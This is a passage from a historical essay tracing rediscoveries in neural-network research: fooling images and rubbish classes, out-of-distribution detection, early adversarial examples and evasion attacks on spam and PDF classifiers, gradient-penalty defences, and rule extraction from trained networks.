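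The RBF network, however, needed 1,000 hidden units, one for each training digit, to recognise digits about as well as the perceptron did with 80. Vasconcelos found a compromise that kept the 80 hidden units but replaced their logistic curve with a bell-shaped one, so that each unit responded only to a narrow band of weighted sums. At a margin of 0.25, this network recognised 86.7% of the digits and rejected 44% of the letters, slightly better than the RBF network at 0.15. *Efficient detection of spurious inputs for improving the robustness of MLP networks* (Vasconcelos, Fairhurst and Bisset, 1995) presented it in a journal and compared it with negative training and RBF networks, so other researchers could find the problem and a partial remedy without obtaining a copy of a thesis from Kent.

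RBF networks can also fail, because their output units, like those of an ordinary network, add a constant to the weighted sum. Vasconcelos constructed a small network in which this constant was 1.13 for one class. For an input far from every centre, all the hidden units output almost 0, so the output for that class is about σ(1.13), or 0.76. The network therefore assigns nearly the whole plane to that class. He never saw this happen in his digit experiments, but he recommended checking a trained network's output when all its hidden units are near 0.

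### Fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues found the same problem by a different method in 2014. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly picks an image from a collection, alters it at random and keeps the new version if the network gives it a higher score for some class than any earlier image. They hoped to produce recognisable images, but within 50 generations they had patterns of noise that a digit-recognition network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence.

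Noise was less effective against a version of AlexNet trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was only 21.59%, although images for 45 of the classes reached at least 99%. Nguyen and colleagues also evolved small networks that compute each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical, repetitive images. After 5,000 generations, their median confidence was 88.11%. Some showed fragments of the right object, such as red stitching on a white background for a baseball. Gradient ascent on the input, much as in inversion, also produced mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99% confidence.

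Different networks shared some of these flaws. Nguyen and colleagues trained two digit readers that differed only in their random starting weights. Both gave the same label to about 46% of the images evolved on one of them. When the scores of three different object classifiers were averaged, evolution still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

Their digit reader was a version of LeNet from the software package Caffe. They mention only one difference from the original, a change in the curve that the units apply. But Caffe's version also replaces LeNet-5's RBF units with a softmax layer, which scales the ten outputs so that they add up to 1. It has no rubbish class, so it must divide all of its confidence among the ten digits whatever the image shows. The fooling experiment therefore tested a network without the parts that LeNet-5's designers had included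 partly to reject non-digits, so it can't show whether the original would have been fooled.

Nguyen and colleagues then tried negative training. They put images that had fooled the digit classifier in an eleventh class, trained a new network, and evolved new images to fool it. They repeated this for 15 iterations, by which time the extra class made up a quarter of the training set. Each network learned to recognise the old fooling images but could still be fooled by newly evolved ones. The median confidence for new fooling images fell to 72.52% for the fourth network but returned to 99.15% for the fifteenth.

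A single round of retraining worked much better on the object classifier. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 fooling images as a 1,001st class, about seven times as many as in an ordinary class, and the median confidence of newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. They suspected that their regular images were easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. To find out what the network had learned, they gave it 70 recognisable pictures from PicBreeder, a website where visitors evolve images of the same type by choosing the ones they like. It correctly identified 45 of them as products of this kind of image generator.

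So the retrained network had learned, at least in part, to recognise the style of one image generator. This is useful against that generator, but it is far from recognising meaningless inputs in general. In 1995, Vasconcelos had similarly objected to using random patterns as negative examples, on the grounds that negative examples protect a network only against inputs that resemble them.

The two explanations of the problem also agree. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a classifier may assign a class a much larger region than its training examples occupy, so an image can lie deep inside the region but far from every example. They proposed generative models as a possible remedy. These also estimate p(X), the probability of the input, so a system could discount confident answers to very improbable inputs. Christopher Bishop had proposed a simpler version in 1994, which estimated the density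 of the training data and flagged inputs where the density was low, as Vasconcelos reported the following year.

### Rubbish from a random number generator

In the same month, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that fooling a digit classifier doesn't require an evolutionary algorithm. Their paper is mainly about slightly altered images, which they argued fool neural networks because the networks behave almost linearly, but an appendix applies the same reasoning to meaningless inputs. A linear model gives its most extreme outputs far from the training data, so random noise with large enough values should fool it.

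"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested several digit classifiers on 10,000 samples of random noise, counting an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 0.5. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums, made errors on 98.35% of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8%. Replacing its softmax layer with ten separate logistic outputs lowered the error rate to 68%. Softmax regression, which has no hidden layer, still made errors on 59.8% of the samples, so depth was not the cause. An RBF network made no errors.

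When a noise sample fools a network, the network usually assigns it to one of a few classes. For example, the maxout network classified 45.3% of the samples it got wrong as fives and none as eights. To reach a particular class, Goodfellow and colleagues added one step along the input gradient. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this succeeded 75.3% of the time on average, so a few attempts could replace thousands of generations of evolutionary search. They concluded that the search procedure produced the elaborate patterns in the fooling images, and that much simpler meaningless images fool networks just as easily. They acknowledged that evolutionary search might still be necessary for a classifier with 1,000 classes.

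After negative training on noise, a maxout network rejected all the noise samples and classified digits as well as before, but noise altered by a single gradient step still fooled it. Negative training had the same weakness in the earlier experiments.

RBF units also had a drawback. As Goodfellow and colleagues described it, a linear unit responds to every input in a certain direction, which helps it recognise unfamiliar examples of a class but also makes it respond to meaningless inputs. An RBF unit avoids responding to meaningless inputs but misses many genuine examples. The researchers tried to combine both advantages in deep networks with RBF and similar units, but every version that resisted altered images well enough fitted its training data poorly.

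According to the appendix, Nguyen and colleagues "re-popularized" the concept of the rubbish class under the name "fooling images", and the traditional remedy, an extra constant output for rubbish, comes from LeCun's 1998 paper.

### From rubbish to out-of-distribution detection

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2019), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used large collections of real images and text from outside the training classes as negative examples, instead of random patterns or fooling images. Many of their image experiments drew on 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. For people who would rather not use it, they later prepared a subset of 300,000 images and removed any that belonged to the CIFAR classes.

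For a classifier, the method minimises

(error on ordinary examples) + λ × (penalty on outliers)

where λ sets the weight of the second term. The penalty is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability, which is 10% each if there are ten classes. This is the softmax counterpart of teaching a perceptron to keep all its outputs low, since softmax outputs have to add up to 1 and cannot all be low.

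Hendrycks and colleagues found that the trained detectors also recognised kinds of outlier absent from their training data. This partly answers the objection from 1995. Real photographs share edges, textures and shapes with one another, so they probably represent likely future outliers much better than random pixels represent handwritten letters. However, detecting outliers from another dataset is easier than withstanding a search for images that fool the detector, the test that negative training failed in 2014.

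They also found that p(X) can be misleading. Some of the best generative models of the time, trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. A system that relied on these probabilities would have accepted the house numbers as especially typical. Outlier exposure reduced this problem, so the generative model needed negative examples here too.

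Researchers now usually call the subject out-of-distribution detection. *Immuno-VLM* (2026) defines the task as detecting test samples from distributions that do not overlap with the training distribution. This definition covers more than meaningless images. A clear photograph of a zebra is out of distribution for a network trained only on cats and dogs, although people can recognize the zebra.

Much of the recent work concerns models that handle both images and text. *OODBench* (2026) tests how well vision-language models perform on out-of-distribution data, and selects that data largely automatically so that other researchers can add new sources. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) uses a multimodal language model to detect out-of-distribution inputs. It cites "Outlier exposure with confidence control", so negative training is still in use under its newer name, outlier exposure. It has become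 harder to define what lies outside the training data, because a model trained on a large part of the web has no list of classes comparable to the ten digits.

### Which results were rediscovered

Nguyen and colleagues asked the same question as the early connectionist researchers, whether a network that classifies well also gives confident answers to inputs that belong to none of its classes, and their main finding was the same. Their evolutionary search was new, but their gradient search and retraining loop closely resemble what Linden and Kindermann had proposed. Nguyen and colleagues added evidence that the problem persisted in a network as large as AlexNet, that fooling images often transfer between networks, and that retraining can work fairly well against one kind of image.

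For the fourth test, there is better evidence than a missing citation. Nguyen and colleagues wrote that they had hoped to produce recognisable images, whereas anyone who had read Lee or Vasconcelos would have expected unrecognisable ones. They did cite the 1998 LeNet paper, which discusses both the rubbish class and the use of RBF units to reject non-characters, but only as the source of the network. People often cite that paper for the network alone, so the citation does not show that they knew those passages. The case is most likely a rediscovery.

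The appendix by Goodfellow and colleagues counts as a revival of the rubbish class because it cites an earlier source for the idea. Its comparison with RBF networks is harder to classify. Lee had reported the advantage of these networks in 1991, and the appendix does not cite him. However, it does cite the LeNet paper, which gives the reason for the advantage, so Goodfellow and colleagues may have learned it there.

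Outlier exposure uses negative training but fails the third test, because its main finding is nearly the opposite of the earlier one. In 1995 the negative examples gave unreliable protection, whereas in the later experiments they protected against outliers the network had not seen. Outlier exposure therefore only resembles the earlier work, so it matters less who had read what.

The repetitions of the early 1990s do not look like rediscoveries either. Smieja and Mühlenbein worked at the GMD, the same institute as Linden and Kindermann, and probably knew of their colleagues' method. Vasconcelos wrote only that Bromley and Denker had used the method again, so they may have read the 1989 paper.

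The early findings on rubbish inputs were thus forgotten in one paper and partly remembered in another from the same month. In the second paper, Goodfellow and colleagues credit LeCun's group for the rubbish class but cite neither the 1993 paper with "Rubbish" in its title nor the 1989 paper that introduced negative training.

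## Small changes that flip the answer, and when their study began

An adversarial example begins as an input that a network classifies correctly. Someone deliberately changes it slightly, and the network's answer becomes wrong, although a person would give the same answer as before. A rubbish input never had a correct answer. If a digit reader confidently reports "7" for both a speckled pattern and a faintly altered 3, it should have rejected the pattern and reported "3" for the altered digit. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his seminar slides *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, described the contrast as one between looking for the smallest change that alters the network's answer and looking for the largest change that leaves it the same.

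Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term and stated the problem exactly. Given an image x, a classifier f and a wrong class l, they looked for the shortest change r such that

f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

They measured the length of r as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Other researchers limit the largest change to any single pixel, which spreads a faint alteration over the whole image, or the total size of all the changes, which tends to concentrate them in a few pixels.

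### Why small changes are enough

Consider a single weighted sum, Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, and suppose an attacker may change each of its n inputs by at most ε. To raise the sum as far as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Each input then contributes ε|wᵢ|, and the total shift is

εmn

where m is the mean absolute weight. The images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 by 28 pixels, so n is 784. If ε and m are both 0.1, the sum shifts by 7.84. That is enough to take a logistic unit from a weighted sum of −3.92, where its output is 0.02, to +3.92, where its output is 0.98, although no pixel has moved by more than a tenth of the range from black to white.

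Random changes of the same size have far less effect, because they mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.1 and the attacker picks the sign of each change by tossing a coin, the typical shift is 0.01 × √784, or 0.28. A network can therefore classify noisy images well and still fail on images with much smaller, deliberately chosen changes.

The more inputs a unit has, the smaller the change to each input needed to flip its answer. The unit from the earlier examples, σ(2x₁ − x₂), has a weighted sum of 2.5 at (1, −0.5). Bringing the sum down to 0, where the output is 0.5, requires a large change of 0.83 in each input. With 784 inputs and the same mean absolute weight, a change of about 0.002 in each would be enough. The small networks that Williams and Lu's group inverted had too few inputs for them to find the effect by chance, but Vasconcelos's digit reader was probably vulnerable.

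*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* made this argument in 2014 and extended it to networks with hidden layers. There the input gradient of the error takes the place of the weights, and the attack consists of one step:

x + ε sign(∇ₓE)

This "fast gradient sign method" needs only one backward pass. On MNIST, it changed each pixel by a quarter of the full range and caused a 99.9% error rate in softmax regression and 89.4% in a maxout network. The maxout network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. People can see changes of that size but can still read the digits easily. In a larger network, a much fainter change switched an image's label from "panda", with 57.7% confidence, to "gibbon", with 99.3%.

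Szegedy and colleagues had imagined adversarial examples as rare "pockets" that random sampling would seldom hit, and other researchers had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. The success of a single straight step counts against that explanation, as do measurements in Szegedy's 2013 paper. Fooling a linear classifier on every training digit took an average distortion of 0.062 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, and fooling a network with two hidden layers took 0.058.

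The linear explanation shows that a small change can have a large effect, but not why training fails to prevent it. Deep networks, unlike linear ones, can in principle represent functions that stay constant around each training example. Shalizi guessed that training does not favor such functions. Ten million images are thinly scattered in a space with so many dimensions, and a network can do well on new images from the same source without behaving smoothly in the gaps. David Choi, a member of his audience, suggested that most points are near some boundary because most of the volume of a high-dimensional region lies close to its surface. Both explanations are compatible with the linear one.

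### Points near the boundary, 1989 to 1992

Much of the method of 2013 already existed in the literature on network inversion. Szegedy and colleagues could not solve their problem exactly, so they minimised

c‖r‖ + (error of x + r for class l)

and searched for a suitable value of c. Linden and Kindermann's search with a pull towards a chosen pattern is nearly the same, if the pattern is a genuine image and the target is a wrong class. The stricter version by Lu and colleagues is closer still to the original problem.

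Early connectionist researchers also knew that inversion could expose mistakes, as Linden's 1992 remark about counterexamples near the class boundaries shows. Hwang, Choi and colleagues (1990), in *Classification boundaries and gradients of trained multilayer perceptrons*, had already turned a similar idea into a training procedure called query learning:

1. Partly train a network with one output to tell two classes apart.
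2. Invert it for an output of ½ to find points on the boundary.
3. Compute the gradient at each point, which shows how sharply the output changes there.
4. Use the points and gradients to generate pairs of new inputs.
5. Ask an "oracle", a source of correct answers, to label them, and continue training.

They reported that this could require far fewer training examples than generating points at random. The idea of an oracle came from learning theory. *Constructing Hidden Units Using Examples and Queries*, by Eric Baum and Kevin Lang, traces it to a 1984 model by Leslie Valiant in which the learner may query any point.

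When Lang and Baum tried query learning on handwritten digits, people could not reliably label the images the program generated, such as a blur midway between a 5 and a 7.

This work's method is close to the one used for adversarial examples, but Hwang's group wanted to locate the boundary with as few labels as possible. As the blurs show, a point near the boundary need not be near any genuine digit. Neither Linden's remark nor the 1990 procedure involves measuring how far a correctly classified image is from the boundary, the distance that turned out to be surprisingly small in 2013.

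### Spam filters and PDF files, 2004 to 2013

Spam filters faced real attackers. A simple filter gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a message. To evade it, a spammer misspells incriminating words and adds words that are common in legitimate mail, starting with those that carry the largest weights. According to *Wild Patterns*, a survey by Biggio and Roli (2017), Dalvi and colleagues showed in 2004 that a few well-chosen edits could get spam past such a filter and leave the message readable. Lowd and Meek studied the same problem soon afterwards.

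The arithmetic is the same as in the linear explanation, but a spammer changes a few words a lot, while an image attacker changes every pixel a little. Early defences therefore spread the weights more evenly, so that a spammer had to change more words. Spreading the weights alone would not help against a small change to every input, because the only property of the weights that affects εmn is their mean absolute value.

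By 2013 some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be safer than linear ones. Šrndić and Laskov attacked a detector of malicious PDF files that used a support vector machine with a nonlinear radial basis function. A support vector machine places the boundary between classes as far as it can from the nearest training examples. Their strongest attack succeeded for only 0.025% of the files. Biggio and Roli explain that the attack was suited to linear classifiers, so its low success rate was little evidence that the detector was robust.

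In 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked nonlinear classifiers directly in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. Their program follows the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the input. If a step goes beyond a permitted distance from the original, the program moves the point back to the edge of the permitted region. They demonstrated the attack by making a linear support vector machine classify an image of a 3 as a 7. They allowed a total change equivalent to turning about 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white, and the altered images only weakly resembled a 7.

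The main test used PDF files, which the classifier represented by counts of about 100 keywords. An attacker can easily add objects to a PDF but can hardly remove any without breaking it, so the counts could only go up. Between 5 and 10 additions almost always got a malicious file past a linear support vector machine. The attack worked nearly as well when the attacker had no access to the classifier's internals and instead trained a substitute on only 100 files labelled by the target classifier.

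Neural networks seemed much harder to fool. The network's output barely changed around most malicious files, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues kept the search going by also pulling it towards known legitimate files, which they called mimicry.

They also noticed that a gradient search tends to move into regions without training data, where nothing constrains the classifier's score, and they recommended classifiers that enclose the legitimate examples more tightly. In 1995, Vasconcelos had already made the same diagnosis and recommended closed boundaries. The later reasoning about these regions was probably another rediscovery, since none of the paper's 26 references deals with network inversion or rubbish inputs, and it traces its gradient method to a 2002 technique by Polina Golland for interpreting kernel classifiers.

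### Imperceptible changes to photographs

According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues wanted to see what deep networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network classify one object as another. They expected to see visible changes to the object or its background. One of them, Dumitru Erhan, had co-written the 2009 paper on activation maximisation, so adversarial examples grew partly out of feature visualisation.

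Szegedy and his colleagues altered photographs of various things so that AlexNet classified them as ostriches. The average distortion was 0.0065, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. They found such changes for every image they tried, on digit classifiers, on AlexNet and on a network with about a billion weights trained on YouTube images. For comparison, they added random noise to MNIST digits, about sixteen times as strong as the adversarial changes. The noisy digits were hard to read, but the classifier still got 51% of them right, while it got none of the adversarial digits right.

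The changes also transferred to other networks. Examples made for a digit network with two hidden layers of 200 units fooled one with layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time, and examples made for the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. Random noise of greater average size fooled neither. Some examples also fooled networks trained on a separate half of the digits. These rates are modest, partly because the search stopped at the smallest change that fooled the original network.

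Szegedy's work was the first to show that the changes could be imperceptible and that they affected the large image models then transforming computer vision. Its evidence of transfer was partly new. Biggio's group had already attacked classifiers using substitute models trained on different data, but those were the same type as the target, whereas Szegedy's examples transferred between networks of different designs.

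### The dispute over the start date

Many papers date the study of adversarial examples from 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues' result became widely known. Biggio and Roli call this the field's main misconception. They date the first important work to 2004, point to even earlier experiments with fake fingerprints, and list a 2007 workshop on machine learning under attack. In their view, deep learning researchers later rediscovered much of what security researchers already knew, including attacks that use substitute models and attacks that repeatedly step along the gradient and return to the permitted region.

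They have an interest in the outcome, since they wrote several of the overlooked papers, but the claim about repeated gradient steps is easy to verify because the 2013 algorithm has exactly that structure. They also treat their discovery and Szegedy's as parallel, made in the same period from different starting points, which makes it simultaneous discovery in Merton's sense. The finding that linear classifiers can be fooled is a better candidate for a forgotten result, because security researchers had known this for nearly a decade.

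Shalizi's slides suggest how little the two groups knew of each other. In November 2014 he told a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University about the new attack: "Someone should try this for a support vector machine." Biggio and colleagues had done so the year before.

The correction is now a standard part of the history. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) again call the 2014 date a "widespread misconception" in their *IEEE Access* survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, and retell the history from the fake fingerprints and spam filters onwards. But they searched only for literature from 2002 onwards, using terms such as "adversarial attack" and "evasion attack". Hwang and Linden wrote earlier and used neither term, so the search could not have found them. The survey also mistakenly lists reference 13 among the works that appear to accept the 2014 date, though a later paragraph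 identifies it as the work of Biggio and Roli.

When the study began depends on which part of it is meant. Research on people who deliberately deceive classifiers goes back at least to 2004. The work of Hwang and Linden isn't part of that research, because it involved no attacker. Researchers were using gradients to find a network's mistakes near its boundaries at least fifteen years before 2004. They did not discover until 2013 that the mistakes lie imperceptibly close to ordinary photographs.

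### Asking for labels and copying them

Szegedy and colleagues also tried training a small digit-recognition network on a mix of ordinary data and adversarial examples, constantly replacing some of the adversarial examples with new ones. This reduced its test error from 1.6% to below 1.2%, but only when they also altered the values inside the network. Dalvi's group had retrained a spam filter on simulated attacks in 2004, an approach Biggio and Roli consider not very different.

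The fast gradient sign method let researchers do such adversarial training with little compute. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on both ordinary digits and freshly altered ones. With some further adjustments, its error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though its average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 91%.

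They described the procedure as a form of active learning in which a "heuristic labeler" gives each new point the label of the nearest training example. Query learning likewise uses gradients to find informative inputs, obtains labels for them and trains again, but Lang and Baum relied on people to supply the labels. Copying labels takes no human effort and avoids the blurred images that those people could not label, but it is safe only if the change is too small to alter the true class. With the mimicry term, Biggio's attack turned a 3 into something that looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7, and copying the label "3" onto such an image could teach the network a mistake.

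Adversarial training therefore resembles query learning but is not a rediscovery of it. Hwang's group wanted to use fewer labelled examples, while Goodfellow's wanted a network that withstands small changes. It is unclear whether Goodfellow and colleagues knew the 1990 papers, since they cite no earlier work in their remark about active learning.

### Double backpropagation

Another early method addressed small changes directly. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, trained networks to change their output as little as possible when the input changes slightly. They published a fuller account in 1992. Their method, double backpropagation, minimises

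E + λ‖∇ₓE‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. One backward pass computes the input gradient, and a second works out how each weight affects the length of that gradient. If the unit σ(2x₁ − x₂) receives the input (0, 0) and its target is 1, the error is 0.125, the input gradient is (−0.25, 0.125) and its squared length is about 0.078. With λ = 1, training would minimise the sum, 0.203.

Drucker and Le Cun wanted better accuracy on unfamiliar characters and were not considering attackers. However, a small change r raises the error by roughly ∇ₓE · r, so a network with a small input gradient should also be harder to fool. But the penalty can be misleading. At (1, −0.5), the same unit's squared gradient is only about 0.00014 because the logistic curve is nearly flat there. A flat curve can stop an attacker's search, as it did with the PDF files, without moving the boundary further away.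 This is one reason tests of defences have so often gone wrong.

The method came back several times under other names. Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2016), in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*, proposed a family of penalties on the input gradient that includes Drucker and Le Cun's, and called it DataGrad. Their review of earlier remedies starts with Szegedy and colleagues, although they cite papers from 1992 and 1994 for the mathematics of second derivatives. They also showed that adversarial training and gradient penalties are closely related. For a small ε, the error on an example altered by the fast gradient sign method is approximately

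E(x) + ε Σᵢ |∂E/∂xᵢ|

so training on such examples also penalises the input gradient, with absolute values in place of squares.

In *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017) give unusually direct evidence of rediscovery by acknowledging their own. They got the idea from a penalty that other researchers used to train image generators, and built a promising first version before finding, one by one, the earlier papers that had proposed it. They traced the method to Drucker and Le Cun and concluded that others, including Ororbia and colleagues, had also found it independently. The search was harder because few of these papers cited one another.

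Their own case passes all four tests. Like Drucker and Le Cun, they wanted better accuracy on new examples, penalised the input gradient and found that it helped, especially with little training data. They suggest that the original experiments were small, with only two hidden layers, because Drucker and Le Cun had to derive the gradients by hand and had slow computers. By 2017, implementing the penalty took two or three lines of code.

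In the same year, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) revived the method in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. They called it "a very old idea", credited it to Drucker and Le Cun, and replaced the squared error with the error function that modern classifiers use. On three datasets of digits and letters, their networks withstood adversarial examples made for other networks about as well as adversarially trained networks did, and generally better when the changes were large. They did worse against examples made specifically for them. Combining the method with adversarial training worked best on house numbers, the only dataset for which they showed the combination.

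Ross and Doshi-Velez believed that nobody had yet analysed double backpropagation as a defence, although another paper had mentioned the possibility. They knew Drucker and Le Cun's work from the early 1990s but had missed a paper by Ororbia and colleagues from the previous year. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) gives a longer list of related penalties and again credits Drucker and Le Cun.

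Most researchers still considered the penalty much weaker than adversarial training. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) found that the penalty's effectiveness depends on the curve f inside the units. Many deep networks use a curve made of straight pieces, so their input gradient changes in jumps and is awkward to train. Networks trained with the penalty and the smooth curves of newer image models scored 52% on ImageNet, against 56% for a leading form of adversarial training, and needed only 60% of the computation. The backpropagation networks of 1991 generally had smooth curves too.

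## Rule extraction: turning a trained network into explicit rules

Rule extraction aims to describe a trained network's behaviour as a whole, whereas fooling images and adversarial examples show it one input at a time. The description can be a list of if-then rules, a decision tree or an automaton, and it should be readable and give the same answers as the network. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, compared a trained network to Fermat's remark about his last theorem, in which he announced a discovery without giving it. They wanted rules so that people could judge whether to rely on a network and other programs could reuse what it had learned.

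By 1995 there were enough methods to fill a survey. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*, sorted them by "translucency", or how far a method looks inside the network:

- Decompositional methods read the weights and turn each hidden and output unit into a rule.
- Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box. They feed it inputs, record its answers and learn rules from the pairs.
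- Eclectic methods do some of both.

The survey also compared the types and quality of the rules that each method produces. *Understanding the data*, a web page on neural methods of knowledge extraction, lists the survey's four aspects of quality as accuracy, fidelity, comprehensibility and consistency.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the rules give the right answer, and fidelity is the share for which they match the network's answer. Comprehensibility is harder to measure, so researchers usually count the rules and the conditions in them.

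Suppose a network is right 90% of the time on a task with two classes. Rules with 95% fidelity could have an accuracy anywhere from 85% to 95%. Perfectly accurate rules would have a fidelity of only 90%, because they would repeat none of the network's mistakes. They would be ideal as a classifier but useless for understanding how the network fails.

With two classes, the rules and the network disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. The share of inputs that both get wrong is therefore

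½ × (network's error rate + rules' error rate − disagreement)

This lets readers work out from published figures how many of a network's mistakes an extracted description repeats, even if the paper did not report the number.

### From weights to rules

Consider a unit with four inputs, A, B, C and D, each either 0 or 1. Every weight is 1 and the bias, a constant added to the weighted sum, is −2.5. The unit fires if the total is above 0. Three active inputs give 0.5 and two give −0.5, so the unit fires when at least three inputs are on. Writing this with ordinary "and" rules takes four of them:

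- A and B and C
- A and B and D
- A and C and D
- B and C and D

The single rule "3 of {A, B, C, D}" is equivalent to four "and" rules, one for each set of three inputs. For a unit that fires when at least 10 of 20 inputs are on, one such rule would replace 184,756 "and" rules.

Finding the "and" rules also takes a lot of computation. The first decompositional methods searched for every subset of a unit's incoming links that guarantees the unit will fire. A unit with n links has 2ⁿ subsets, which is 16 for four links and over a million for 20. Kazumi Saito and Ryohei Nakano, who published one of these methods in 1988, allowed at most four conditions per rule. According to Towell and Shavlik, they still got more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs.

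Towell and Shavlik searched for "M of N" rules directly. They started with a set of imperfect rules from a textbook or the research literature, built a network that encoded them, and trained it on examples. Their method then turned the trained network back into rules:

1. Group each unit's incoming links by weight, merging groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other.
2. Give every link in a group the group's average weight.
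3. Remove any group that cannot change whether the unit fires, or never needs to for a training example.
4. Freeze the weights and retrain the biases to repair the damage from the first three steps.
5. Write each unit as a rule that compares a weighted count of conditions with a threshold.
6. Rewrite the rule without weights if this takes no more than five rules.

In their illustration, a unit has four links with an average weight of 1.1 and three with an average of 6.1, and it fires when the weighted sum exceeds 11. One heavy link and all four light ones add up to only 10.5, while two heavy links reach 12.2. The light links therefore never affect whether the unit fires, and the rule is "2 of 3", meaning at least two of the three heavy links must be active. The method's running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of links per unit, instead of exponentially.

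They tested the M-of-N method on two tasks from molecular biology. One was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA where cells start reading a gene, from 106 examples. The other was to find splice junctions, the boundaries of segments that cells cut out when making proteins, from 1,000 examples. The extracted rules matched the network's answers on 99% of the training examples for promoters and 93% for splice junctions. Their version of the subset search matched about 87% on both tasks and produced more than 300 rules for each. The M-of-N method reduced a promoter network of 3,000 links to nine rules.

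The original rules from the literature included several about the twist of the DNA helix, but the extracted promoter rules also showed that the trained network had learned to ignore them. Another program, which revised the rules without a neural network, dropped them too.

When a network was wrong, however, the M-of-N rules gave the same answer only 31% of the time for splice junctions and 10% for promoters. These percentages rest on few cases, since the splice-junction figures imply that the network got only about 3% of its training examples wrong. Towell and Shavlik were mainly interested in accuracy, so the disagreement was welcome. They thought extraction removed weak links that had fitted accidents of the training data, which would explain why the splice-junction rules did slightly better than the network on new examples. But someone who read only the rules would not learn about the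 errors those links caused in the network.

The method also depended on strong assumptions. The network had to start from readable rules, its units had to be almost fully on or off, and training could not change what each unit stood for.

### TREPAN: questioning the network

Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, needed none of these assumptions. Their pedagogical method, TREPAN, builds a decision tree, which classifies an input by applying a series of tests to it. TREPAN uses the network as the oracle, the role that people played in the query learning of 1990, so it can get any number of labelled examples without human labelling.

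The tree starts with a single node. At each step, TREPAN expands the node n with the highest value of

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node. A node that receives 40% of the inputs and agrees with the network on 95% of them scores 0.02. One that receives only 10% but agrees on 70% scores 0.03, so TREPAN expands it first. The questions can take the M-of-N form.

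Ordinary tree-learning programs have few examples left by the time they reach the lower branches, so they often choose poor questions there. TREPAN generates extra inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path to a node and has the network classify them. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 inputs to choose each question and stopped at 15 questions per tree. C4.5, the comparison program in the table below, learned its trees from the training data alone.

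| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions in tree: C4.5 | Questions in tree: TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

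The trees learned from networks were more accurate than the trees learned from data on all four tasks, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. They also had fewer questions, but M-of-N questions are longer, and the two kinds of tree mostly had similar numbers of symbols.

Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on test examples, which is stricter than using training examples. They did not report it separately for the network's mistakes, but the formula above gives an estimate for the two-class tasks. On promoters, the network's error rate was 9.4%, the tree's was 12.4%, and they disagreed on 14.3% of examples. They were therefore both wrong on about 3.8% of examples, so the tree repeated only 40% of the network's mistakes. On the voting task, it repeated about 83%.

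TREPAN picks each feature's value separately when it generates extra inputs, so it can produce combinations that never occur in real data. Multilayer perceptrons often classify such rubbish inputs with unwarranted confidence. Some of the tree's questions may therefore describe how the network treats rubbish inputs, and a fidelity score from ordinary test examples would not measure how accurately they do so.

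### Automata from recurrent networks

Tickle, Andrews and colleagues observed in *Truth will come to light* (1998) that most techniques still extracted rules from feedforward networks, which process each input in a single pass from input layer to output layer. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a set of internal values, its state, from each symbol to the next. A finite automaton also reads one symbol at a time, but its state is always one of a fixed list. For example, an automaton that accepts strings of 0s and 1s unless they contain three 0s in a row needs four states. Three track whether the string so far ends in no, one or two 0s, and the fourth rejects the string, whatever follows, once three 0s in a row have appeared.

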